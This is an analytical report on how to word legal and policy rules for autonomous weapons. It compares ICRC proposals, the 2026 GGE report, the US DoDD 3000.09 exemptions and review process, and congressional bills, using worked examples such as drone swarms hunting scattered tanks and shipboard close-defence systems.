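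Requiring a person to choose the target separates these cases better and has some support in existing law. *Target Selection by Machines*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, examines the duty to verify a target before attacking it. Danish, Norwegian and American military manuals all tie this duty to the specific person or object under attack. An operator who picks the target can finish verifying it before launch, but one who activates a weapon that selects its own target cannot, because nobody yet knows which object it will find. This argument is strong against a drone that searches for hours but weaker against a Phalanx in automatic mode, since Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol requires only feasible checks, and very few are feasible in the last seconds.

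Governments disagree about how early the human decision may come. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, records that the Chair asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control during selection and engagement, and whether "context-appropriate human judgement and control" could be more indirect, for instance before the weapon selects a target. Turkey later stated for the record that the GGE's text does not require constant direct control. In a separate United Nations transcript, another delegation wanted to keep the concept of human control because it helps determine who is legally responsible for a violation.

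The position of the word "human" can affect what a rule requires. In the last week of talks, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegations to attach it to both "judgment" and "control". The Chair's later summary of the adopted report, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, refers to "such control and human judgment", where "human" describes only the judgment. A government could argue that this phrase allows software to exercise the control. The rest of the report might defeat that argument, but national drafters can prevent it by writing "human judgment and human control".

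A conjunction can change the scope just as much. The Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes a November 2024 draft about systems that "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. Because of the "or", the draft might have covered a missile that identifies and engages a ship that a sailor selected. The 2026 wording requires all three functions, so it excludes that missile.

The drafter also has to define selection, because an operator who accepts fifty of a computer's suggestions without looking at them has not really selected anything. The rule could say that an operator selects a target only after seeing the evidence for it and having a real chance to reject it. Approving an unseen list would then be a breach, although the rule could not make operators pay attention to the evidence.

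### Limits on targets, area and time

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two limits on what an autonomous weapon may attack. The first prohibits weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The language resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects these weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

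The prohibition covers both how engineers design a weapon and how soldiers use it, so an army could not take a drone built to attack vehicles and set it to target infantry. It also forbids development, which a default covering only fielding and use would allow.

The second proposal restricts autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank is much less likely to change status while a weapon is on its way. The drawback is that an army could not send an autonomous weapon against lorries full of shells, even where attacking them would be lawful. Under a semi-autonomous default, it could still attack the lorries if an operator selected them.

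Earlier GGE drafts included a restriction to objects that are military by nature, but the July 2026 draft contained neither that restriction nor a ban on anti-personnel systems. On 3 December, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for such a ban.

Limits on area, duration and number of engagements address the risk that surroundings change after a person last checks them. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that older autonomous defences were easier to control because the user was on site and the target profiles were simple, such as munitions in the sky. A drone that hunts vehicles far from its operator may have neither advantage. A shorter search in a smaller area leaves less chance for civilian traffic to enter, and a cap on engagements limits the damage if the target profile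 is wrong. A condition that no civilians be present is only as reliable as the last check, so the rule should say who checks and how recent the check must be.

Most of these limits belong in the exceptions to a restrictive default, because the default already bars weapons from searching for their own targets. The ICRC's design is more permissive, so it needs them in the main rule.

### Four wordings side by side

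The GGE's report also contains operative rules, which by the Chair's account require control and human judgment to ensure that attacks comply with the law, along with measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. The ICRC praised the July draft for prohibiting the use of autonomous weapons when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as humanitarian law requires. Human Rights Watch wanted to keep draft measures that allowed only humans to change the target and mission parameters and that let people deactivate the weapon.

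These measures are open to broad interpretation. Turkey said it understands one of them to still allow autonomous functions, including self-protection, within parameters that a person authorised earlier. On that reading, a drone might shoot back at whatever fired on it without further human approval, so one mistaken shot could lead to an exchange of fire.

Some of the wording grew weaker as the deadline approached. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before adoption, the Chair explains that it is difficult to ensure that people understand a weapon. The revised text therefore required only that they can understand it. An army might meet that standard with a manual that its operators never read. The Chair also removed a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, among other things, because some delegations rejected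 "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria regretted the removal. A government writing rules for its own forces doesn't face this problem with "shall" and "should", because it can give them orders.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticizes the final report for not fully reflecting the progress delegations had made, but describes it as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Turkey insists that the references to control and judgment create no new legal standard.

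The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is deliberately vague, according to a 2016 US statement that Just Security cites, so it can cover both a ship's gun and a drone over a town. But two officials could review the same drone and reach opposite conclusions without either misreading the directive.

Russia, which opposes new restrictions, told the other parties in September 2026 that human control is important but that each state should decide what form it takes. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. At the same meeting, Austria warned that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law.

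| Wording | What it forbids | What it leaves open | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC proposals | Autonomous weapons that target people, and autonomous attacks on objects that are not military by nature | Attacks on crewed tanks, ships and aircraft | Russia sees no need for new prohibitions |
| GGE report, September 2026 | Little or nothing beyond existing law, on Turkey's reading | How early a person may exercise control | The ICRC, Austria and Human Rights Watch wanted stronger text |
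| US directive | Designs that do not allow "appropriate" human judgment | Which level is appropriate | Just Security notes that the standard has no agreed definition |
| Russia's position | Nothing new | The form and method of control | Austria fears conflicting national interpretations |

### May the swarm hunt the scattered tanks?

Drafters can find weak points in a text by applying it to concrete cases. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Lopez Conte, 2026) collects realistic scenarios for the UN's disarmament research institute. Just Security describes a particularly hard case, in which scouts see a tank formation, but it scatters before a drone swarm arrives 20 minutes later.

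The US directive counts a particular tank formation as a "specific target group", which a semi-autonomous weapon may attack, but Just Security says it is unclear how tightly bound such a group must be. The swarm may pursue the tanks if the group means those individual tanks wherever they go, but if it means the formation, the group no longer exists. Just Security leans towards the second view, arguing that a search for individual tanks would break the chain of human judgment even if the swarm stayed in its assigned area. It also says it is unclear whether the commander who approved the first target would be responsible for an unlawful strike. Even if the swarm counts as autonomous, the directive does not prohibit the attack, though the weapon may need the extra review.

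The original selection quickly becomes less reliable, as a rough calculation shows. Twenty minutes after the scouts saw the tanks, the circle that could contain them has a radius of 10 km and covers about 314 square kilometres. Suppose the formation had ten tanks, now spread evenly over the circle, and there is also one other vehicle that fits the target profile in every 10 square kilometres, or about 31 in total. A drone that strikes the first match it finds then has only a 24% chance of hitting a tank from the formation. If only five minutes had passed, the circle would cover about 20 square kilometres and contain two other vehicles, and the chance would be 83%.

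Searching a smaller part of the circle would reduce the number of strikes but would not improve these odds, because it would leave out the formation's tanks and other vehicles in the same proportion. A cap of ten strikes would also limit the damage, but after 20 minutes seven or eight of the ten would probably hit something the commander never selected, such as an enemy tank from another unit (a lawful target), an abandoned wreck or one of the brigade's own tanks. Real tanks would head for the nearest cover instead of spreading evenly, so a drone that searched nearby woods might do better. Even so, the validity of the selection depends more on the time since a person last saw the tanks than on the size of the search area.

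The GGE's Chair addressed a similar question when recording how to read the report's description of an autonomous weapon. A "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a formation they identified. If they specify only a class of targets and the system selects which members to attack, the weapon falls within the description. A swarm hunting for any tank of the right model counts as autonomous, while one that can only follow ten identified tanks does not. A swarm that can do both is harder to classify. The emphasis on capability suggests that it always counts as autonomous, but the passage on specific groups suggests that the answer depends on its orders. The Chair said only to read the provisions together.

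The GGE's text does not make the hunt unlawful just because it counts as autonomous. The commander would still have to exercise judgment and comply with humanitarian law, which would be difficult across 314 square kilometres of countryside that nobody had checked for civilians. The ICRC's two proposals would not stop the hunt either, since tanks are military by nature and the target profile describes a vehicle. Its older proposals to limit the duration and area of an attack would probably stop it. Russia would let the government that owns the swarm choose the form of control.

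A restrictive default can give a firmer answer if it defines the group. For example:

*No one may use a weapon against a target unless an operator has selected that target, either individually or as a member of a specific group. A group is specific only if the operator has identified its members and the weapon can reliably tell them from everything else in the area.*

Under this wording, the swarm may strike the scattered tanks if a scout drone has tracked each one continuously and passes on their positions. If tracking has been lost but the radio link works, an operator can look at the new pictures and select the tanks again. If both tracking and the link have been lost, the swarm has to abort unless the brigade has an exception. This is a real drawback of the default, because the brigade may lose the chance to destroy ten tanks that will attack it the next day.

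### Whether targeting software counts as a weapon

Suppose a program combines sensor reports, selects a truck to strike, and sends the coordinates to an ordinary guided missile. An inspector who saw only the missile would find nothing autonomous about it. CSIS argued in 2026 that definitions should cover the software because strike decisions increasingly happen there. It proposed defining an autonomous weapon system as "any agent" that, once activated, can select and engage targets without a human operator, whether it runs inside a munition or in the software commanding one.

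The US definition may already cover this case. Sari (2026), a legal scholar's working paper on target selection, points out that the directive defines an operator as a person. A missile is semi-autonomous only if an operator has selected its target. Since a program cannot be an operator, the program and the missile together look like an autonomous weapon system. CSIS's change would still be useful because reviewers would have to examine the program itself, and one faulty update to it could misdirect every missile it controls.

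CSIS also describes the scope of its proposal more broadly, as any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill or destruction. That could include software that only recommends targets, such as Maven, and perhaps software that plans routes. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), treats assistance separately, giving the example of a computer vision system that points out objects to its operator but cannot act against them. If every such aid counted as a weapon, reviewers would have to examine much of an army's software, leaving less time for the programs that can start a strike by themselves.

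The GGE's phrase "operating together" raises the same problem. An earlier draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), required the components to be "functionally integrated". Writing on EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the older wording excluded the station. The Chair said the new phrase means the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a network of sensors and weapons, different sensors may find the target on different days, so it may be impossible to list the weapon's parts in advance. Governments might then have to conduct a legal weapons review of any sensor that could contribute to an autonomous attack.

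A default that applies to the attack does not need such a list. If no person selected the target, the strike requires an exception, whichever computer made the choice. The drafter can also require testing before use for any program that can send a weapon against a target without a person's approval. The weather station falls outside both rules, as does Maven if a person actually chooses among its recommendations. Preventing another strike like the one in Minab would therefore take separate rules on how old the intelligence may be and how much checking each target receives.

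## Writing standing exceptions for defensive systems

A default that requires a person to select every target would forbid a ship's crew from leaving a Phalanx gun in automatic mode, even with several missiles seconds away. Most proposals therefore make an exception for close defence. The US directive exempts such defences from the extra senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate, accepts that an exception of this kind "may be legitimate". In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) propose a treaty ban but would still exempt some defences.

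Close defence is easier to accept than other uses because the decision window can be too short for a person, the targets are objects such as missiles and shells, the fighting stays in a known area, and an operator can stop the system. Many weapons meet only some of these conditions. A gun that defends a base against slow drones, for example, operates in a known area, but its operator may have minutes to decide. An exception therefore has to state each condition separately.

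### How crews set up automatic defences

People make most of the decisions about an automatic defence before an attack begins. On a ship with a Phalanx, the crew decides when to switch the gun to automatic and must keep friendly aircraft out of its way. The gun's radars then scan for objects flying toward the ship, and its computer fires at those whose speed and course match a missile's. The radars also track the bullets so the computer can correct the aim.

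The computer can misidentify its target. In February 1991, during the same Iraqi missile attack that HMS Gloucester defeated, the American frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. The gun fired at a cloud of chaff, radar-reflecting strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released as a decoy, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

Aegis, which controls a warship's longer-range interceptors, grew out of failed live-fire tests, mostly in the 1960s. In CSIS's *The Aegis Approach with Rear Admiral Tom Druggan*, Druggan recalls that the Navy knew its older weapons could not stop many missiles attacking at almost the same time. An Aegis crew writes rules, called doctrine statements, for tracks with a given combination of speed, altitude, course, distance and identity. One rule might let the ship fire automatically at anything that approaches below 30 metres at more than 250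 m/s, while another requires an officer's approval for everything else. Whoever writes the first rule is deciding in advance about every object that will match it. The crew can change the rules as the situation changes, and can block all launches with a physical key.

A Patriot crew enters the places it must protect and the criteria for classifying tracks, then chooses semi-automatic or automatic operation. Launcher readiness is a separate setting. In 2003, commanders overlooked how the two settings combine, which led to a Patriot shooting down an F/A-18.

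Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts short-range rockets, depends heavily on a map of the areas officers have marked for protection. Its radar follows a rocket early in its flight, and the computer predicts where it will land. If that point is outside the marked areas, the battery doesn't fire, which saves an interceptor. Crew members watch the engagements and can intervene. The method works well because an unguided rocket follows a predictable path, unlike a drone, which can turn.

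An exception that just listed approved systems would overlook how much their settings matter. The same Aegis ship can automatically fire only at sea-skimming missiles or at every unidentified aircraft within range, depending on which rules its crew has activated.

### What the US directive exempts

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) lists the uses that do not need senior review. Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) compares the directive with the 2012 version, which was narrower in several places.

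| Use | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt, but those on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets if communications fail | Exempt if they have no autonomous mode |
| Defence of bases with people | Supervised weapons, for local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks; no human targets | The same limits, but the weapon may be away from the base |
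| Defence of crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft | The same limits, with the weapon on board | The same limits, with the weapon on board or connected by a network |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not exempt | Supervised weapons and materiel targets only |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some jamming | Exempt without supervision | Exempt without supervision |

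An exempt weapon skips only the senior review. Engineers must still test it, lawyers must review it, and it must finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intends. The limit on area was new in 2023, and Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and area.

The exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. The Department of Defense tells its purchasing officials to document that a weapon's intended use is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre points out that before 2023, the purchasing process did not require officials to check whether a use was exempt. Commanders also may not use or modify a weapon outside the exempt uses without specific approval. A Patriot battery is exempt while it defends an airfield against a missile attack, but not if its commander sets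 it to fire automatically at distant aircraft that are not attacking.

The change to the first row of the table closes a gap. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when it loses contact has an autonomous mode, so it no longer counts as semi-autonomous, whatever the reason for the switch. Aegis and Patriot also have autonomous modes, but they remain exempt from the review when their use fits the clauses on close defence. Scharre therefore goes too far when he adds that any weapon with an autonomous mode must now be reviewed.

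### What each limit does

"Operator-supervised" means the operator can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon fails. The 2012 exemption covered only weapons with people nearby, who could shut them down by hand. Under the 2023 text, the weapon may be kilometres from its operator, who then depends on a communications link to control it.

The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. On a strict reading, a remote gun that keeps choosing targets after losing its link is therefore not operator-supervised, and not exempt. A new rule should say so explicitly. An enemy could then stop the gun from firing by jamming its link, so a base that expects jamming would need a cable to the gun or an operator beside it.

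The limit to materiel targets replaced the 2012 ban on "selecting humans as targets", and Scharre thinks the substance is the same. The limit covers only what the weapon may aim at, so an interceptor that destroys a rocket over a city can still drop debris on the people below. Human Rights Watch complains that the 2023 directive appears to count only force against the wrong target as an unintended engagement, and so overlooks such harm. The full definition partly addresses this complaint, since it also includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage".

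The phrase "time-critical or saturation attacks" is meant to limit automatic fire to attacks that people cannot handle. But the directive defines neither term, so a commander could call a single slow drone time-critical because it is two minutes away. A drafter can make both terms measurable by defining an attack as time-critical if it leaves less time to decide than trained operators need, and as a saturation attack if it involves more threats than the operators on duty can handle.

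The terms "local defense" and "intercept" restrict the exception as much as the better-known limits do. They keep the weapon close to what it protects and direct it at the attack itself, not at the attacker's bases.

Some weapons need no exemption because the directive does not apply to them. It excludes mines, for example, so apparently none of these limits would apply to the CAPTOR mine, which releases a torpedo. A restrictive default that excluded weapons by name would have the same weakness.

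### A stricter test of necessity

Gubrud and Altmann would permit automatic fire only against incoming projectiles, only to defend vehicles or places with people in them, and only under an accountable supervisor. The system may never engage people, and as far as feasible it must give the supervisor enough information and time to stop a mistaken engagement. If a human reaction is possible, the system must wait for it until "imperative safety reasons compel an automatic response".

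The US exemption depends on the kind of attack a weapon is meant to stop, whereas Gubrud and Altmann's test applies to every engagement. In the earlier example, a ship faces one missile flying at 300 m/s. In an ordinary automatic mode, the ship could fire as soon as it was tracking the missile. Under the stricter test, the crew would have about 62 seconds to decide, and the ship would fire by itself only when the missile was 6.7 km away.

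Waiting that long rules out a second shot, but a drafter can preserve that option by setting an earlier deadline. If the ship needs 5 seconds to assess the first shot, the first interception has to happen about 8.2 km away, so the ship must fire by the time the missile is 10.9 km away. The crew still has about 48 seconds, 14 fewer than before. Against a missile at 900 m/s, the ship would have to fire first when the missile was 29 km away and still below the radar horizon, so no rule could allow a second shot.

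The deadline also comes earlier when several missiles arrive together. If four of the slower missiles approach at once and the ship can guide only two interceptors at a time, it has to launch the first pair about seven seconds before the second. The machine should calculate the last safe moment for the whole attack, with a margin for interceptors that fly slower than expected. The ship could be lost if the margin is too small, but too large a margin would make the test permit ordinary automatic fire again.

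A crew that knows the machine will fire without its approval may also stop judging the tracks and let the countdown run out. Training can reduce this risk, but a safer design would require the crew to approve firing on any track that might be a crewed aircraft, and would let the machine fire without a response only on other tracks.

Gubrud and Altmann's list of treaty duties requires a human to select the target for each use of force by a robotic weapon and does not include the exception. Negotiators who adopted the test would have to add the exception to that duty, or the two parts of the treaty would conflict.

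### Where defence becomes attack

**Interceptor drones** can follow a target far from the site they protect. If an interceptor flies at 80 m/s and starts 6 km behind an attacking drone that flies at 50 m/s, it catches up after 200 seconds and 16 km. If the attacker flies at 70 m/s, the chase lasts ten minutes and covers 48 km, perhaps over a town. A limit on the target's distance at launch would not prevent this, so the exception should define a volume of airspace and require the interceptor to break off at its edge, or earlier if the target turns away. A person can select the target for a longer chase, since several minutes is enough time for that.

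The record of older defences is a poor guide to these drones. ARI argues that the most urgent problem is that modern AI is being used in more settings than earlier, more bounded autonomous systems were. An interceptor that recognises its targets by camera as it flies over houses is a good example.

A defended area can also grow through policies that don't concern autonomy. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* summarises a December 2025 memorandum on countering drones at American bases. Commanders may now act beyond the fence line, protect mobile assets and treat unauthorised surveillance as a threat. The department deliberately avoided "overly prescriptive engagement criteria". But a drone that only takes photographs is not carrying out a time-critical or saturation attack, so the directive's clause on defending bases would not cover a weapon that selected such drones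 by itself, even where the commander had authority to shoot them down.

**Strikes on the launcher** are harder to call defence. A radar that tracks a rocket can also locate its launcher, and software could fire a missile back within seconds. That missile would not stop the rocket already in the air, and it could provoke retaliation. The US wording for bases and crewed ships covers only intercepting attacks, so it excludes such strikes. The default should apply to them even though the launcher may fire again, because interceptors can deal with the next rockets while a person checks what is beside the launcher.

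The clause on **uncrewed vehicles** is the loosest in the 2023 directive. It contains none of the words "local", "intercept", "time-critical" or "saturation". Scharre notes that the Pentagon can now put a supervised system such as Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without any special approval. Read literally, the clause also allows a supervised weapon to destroy radars and launchers on the ground to protect a drone on a bombing mission, without senior review. The drone's owner decides where to send it, so this could happen deep inside enemy territory. The clause's drafters may not have intended to allow this.

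The need for an exception is also weaker here, because nobody dies when an uncrewed boat sinks. In the earlier comparison, one wrongful engagement did twice as much harm as the loss of a ship or radar. If an uncrewed boat is worth a twentieth of such an asset, an automatic gun would have to save more than 40 of them to outweigh one wrongful engagement. Just Security mentions armed jet skis that the Pentagon is reportedly developing under Project Whiplash, which might be worth even less.

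An uncrewed ship that carries interceptors for a crewed fleet is a better candidate for an exception, because losing it would expose the fleet's crews to attack. An exception can cover it as part of the fleet's defence if it stays near the fleet and fires automatically only at incoming munitions.

Anti-radar loitering munitions such as the Harpy do not intercept anything, although they attack objects and their users can argue that destroying enemy radars protects friendly aircraft. Under the US directive, a homing missile fired at a known radar can count as semi-autonomous even if it locks on after launch, as long as its users' tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only targets an operator selected. The Harpy is designed to find radars that nobody has selected, so under a restrictive default it should need a case-by-case exception.

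**Crewed aircraft** are materiel under the US directive, but not projectiles under Gubrud and Altmann's test. Air defence was first automated to counter them. CNAS (2021) traces the first steps to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, in which Japanese pilots crashed their aircraft into ships. The American SAGE system of the late 1950s automatically turned radar reports into tracks and showed which defences were in range, but operators gave the order to engage.

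That division of work still suits attacks by crewed aircraft. A jet approaching low at 300 m/s leaves the crew in the example about a minute, so a person can usually decide. Human approval does not guarantee the right decision, as the Vincennes case showed, but it lets the crew use information that is not in the track, such as an airline timetable or a radio call.

An exception can limit automatic fire to tracks that no crewed aircraft could produce, such as a ballistic arc or a flight at 900 m/s a few metres above the sea. Testers would have to test the criteria against friendly jets flying unusual manoeuvres, since a Patriot system classified a Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile in 2003. A subsonic cruise missile can look like a jet on radar, so an operator would have to approve fire on it. One operator in the example can approve fire on only six such missiles, so a larger attack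 would require group approvals, more operators, or a commander's order permitting automatic fire for a stated period in airspace closed to other traffic.

### Faster approval of counter-drone weapons

Weapons under a standing exception still need ordinary approvals, and the Pentagon is trying to speed these up for counter-drone systems. In a memorandum of 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to treat delays as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). According to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The armed services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

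The memorandum targets delays in cybersecurity and radio frequency approvals and in safety and legal reviews. It does not target senior review under the autonomy directive, and it leaves the rules on operational use unchanged. It still matters for exempt weapons, because they skip senior review and rely on the checks that the Pentagon now wants to speed up.

Reusing a safety review makes sense when nothing has changed, but officials have to be able to recognise a material change. An update that helps an interceptor recognise a new kind of drone might also make it more likely to attack a light aircraft. Under the autonomy directive, weapons that have passed senior review need another if their algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. A standing exception could require a new check of an exempt weapon after any of the same changes.

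In a corrected memorandum of 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). An official who expects to answer for every refusal has a reason to approve doubtful cases. Recording the risk of action as well, such as the chance of hitting a civilian aircraft, would offset some of that pressure. The new version also drops a line about coordinating a fielding review with a particular deputy general counsel, apparently because the text no longer includes that lawyer's post. The change does not show that the Pentagon has abandoned the review.

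### Conditions for a close-defence exception

A rule could permit automatic fire without a separate application only when all of these conditions hold.

| Condition | Loophole it closes |
|---|---|
| The weapon intercepts munitions or uncrewed vehicles that are already attacking | Automatic strikes on launchers, radars or bases in the name of defence |
| The target's track is one that no crewed aircraft could produce, unless a commander has approved automatic fire for a stated period in closed airspace | Treating an aircraft with people on board as mere materiel |
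| The weapon protects people, or a platform whose loss would directly expose them | Sending a cheap drone into enemy territory and then "defending" it |
| The weapon fires only inside airspace marked in advance, and interceptors break off at the edge | Long chases and a defended area that keeps growing |
| The decision window is shorter than trained operators need, or the threats outnumber what they can clear | Calling every attack time-critical |
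| The machine waits for a human decision until the last safe moment for the whole attack | Excluding the crew when it has time to decide |
| An operator can stop the weapon, which also stops selecting targets if a remote operator loses contact | Supervision that exists only while the link works |
| A named officer approves the settings and turns on automatic mode for a limited period | Leaving the mode on in quiet weeks, when most aircraft nearby are friendly or civilian |
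| The crew plans its fields of fire around people, ships and buildings that stray rounds or debris could hit | Counting an engagement as safe because the weapon aimed at an object |
| A substantial change in software, targets or surroundings requires a new check | Using an old approval for what has become a different weapon |

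## Approving exceptions case by case within one government

No list of standing exceptions can cover every weapon an armed force may have good reason to want. For example, under a restrictive default, a navy that wanted a radar-hunting drone like the Harpy would have to apply for permission to use it.

The closest existing procedure to a case-by-case exception is the senior review in the US Department of Defense's 2023 directive. Reviewers must settle the same questions, such as what evidence is enough and when a need is too urgent to wait for it, although the directive contains no prohibition for them to lift.

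### How the US senior review works

Suppose the US Navy wanted a radar-hunting drone of this kind. The review applies to any autonomous weapon whose intended use falls outside the directive's exempt classes, even if the weapon also has a semi-autonomous mode. The Navy would need approval before formal development, which for most weapons begins after the preliminary design review, and again before fielding. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, so the Navy could not avoid the second approval by calling the drone a prototype.

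Three officials must all approve a weapon before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest American officer, take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and military staff supports them and advises the armed services on whether a weapon needs the review.

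| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its displays and its crews' training allow it |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Test results are available, and engineers have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly |
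| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the full review |

Before development, the officials also check that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and keeps engagements within the intended time and area. The Navy might have to show that the drone is designed to turn back at the edge of its search area and to tell an air-defence radar from the navigation radar on a fishing boat. Before fielding, the Navy would have to show in tests that the drone does both.

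The directive sets no numerical limit on how often the drone may fail. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It also says that minimising failures does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target. One group of officials could therefore approve a drone that strikes the wrong object once in 100 attacks, and another could reject one that does so once in 1,000.

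An approval does not expire, but the Navy would need a new one if it substantially modified the drone. If the enemy learned to fool the unmodified drone, the directive's monitoring rules could lead to more testing but would not automatically require the senior officials to review the drone again.

### Skipping the review in an emergency

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Any one of the four reviewing officials may request a waiver without the others' agreement. An official who cannot persuade two reluctant colleagues can therefore seek a waiver instead, but the deputy secretary must accept that the need is urgent. The directive neither defines urgency nor limits how long the waiver lasts.

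The waiver removes the two senior approvals and the checks that go with them. Other parts of the directive still require the service to test the weapon realistically, obtain a legal review and train its operators. But the urgency that prompted the waiver could also lead the service to shorten the tests, without a senior panel reviewing them.

A 2025 law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of such waivers. Legislators can then ask why a weapon could not wait, but they would need a new law or budget pressure to stop it.

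### What is known about the review's use

Some officers may never have applied because they thought approval was impossible. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a person somewhere in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong".

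The Pentagon has disclosed very little about what happens to weapons that reach the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that in September 2023 a spokesperson said the department was always evaluating which reviews potential systems needed, but could not comment on any particular weapon. There is no known public count of approvals, refusals or waivers.

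Outsiders cannot judge how strict the review is without a count of its decisions. A low number of refusals might mean officials approve nearly everything, or the services drop weak proposals before submitting them. The Pentagon could publish yearly totals for applications, approvals with conditions, refusals and waivers without revealing how any weapon performs.

### The update ordered in June 2026

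President Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, according to CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The White House text gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review of it every year after that. By early December, no updated version had appeared publicly. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or withheld the new text, so any changes to the senior review or its waiver remain unknown.

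The memorandum leaves open whether the Pentagon should keep the senior review. One passage directs national security agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Another requires rigorous testing and says that AI systems must be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct them. An official could cite the first passage to shorten the review and the second to defend it. The memorandum also orders a classified annex, so some of the new guidance may never become public.

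Democrats in Congress worried that the update would weaken human control. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the department was considering, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The 2023 text does not require a person in the loop, so the official repeated a mistake Pelini had made five years earlier. A new directive that did require one would be much stricter.

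Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that the current text could adapt to new technology and that the update was not a great concern, because the military wants weapons that work reliably. Horowitz also thought Congress could make a difference by putting the human role in decisions about force into law. A law would be harder to change than a directive, which would appeal to people who distrust the Pentagon but worry those who expect the technology to change quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI may be out of date six months after officials write it.

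### Proposals in Congress

Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, proposes the most detailed conditions for an exception. It would prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", but let the secretary of defense waive the prohibition for a particular system. This waiver is a case-by-case exception because, unlike the directive's, it permits something otherwise prohibited.

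Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, drafted a looser version as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The draft is dated 16 June, and it is unclear whether the House adopted it. In July, Barrett and two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. By then, the Senate Armed Services Committee had put its own rules into the Senate's defence bill.

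| Measure | Who grants the exception or approval | Ground | Duration | Evidence | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 directive, senior review | Three senior officials together | The weapon meets the listed requirements | Until a substantial modification | Tests and legal review, with no maximum error rate | None required by the directive |
| 2023 directive, review waiver | Deputy secretary | Urgent military need | No stated limit | None specified | Notice to Congress under the 2025 law |
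| Slotkin's bill | Secretary, who may not delegate | Extraordinary circumstances affecting national security | One year, renewable | Error rate no higher than trained operators' | Notice to Congress within five days |
| Barrett's amendment | Secretary | Imminent threat to national security | No maximum | None specified | Report to Congress within five days |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | No case-by-case exception reported | Standing exemption for missile defence | Not applicable | Not applicable | None reported |
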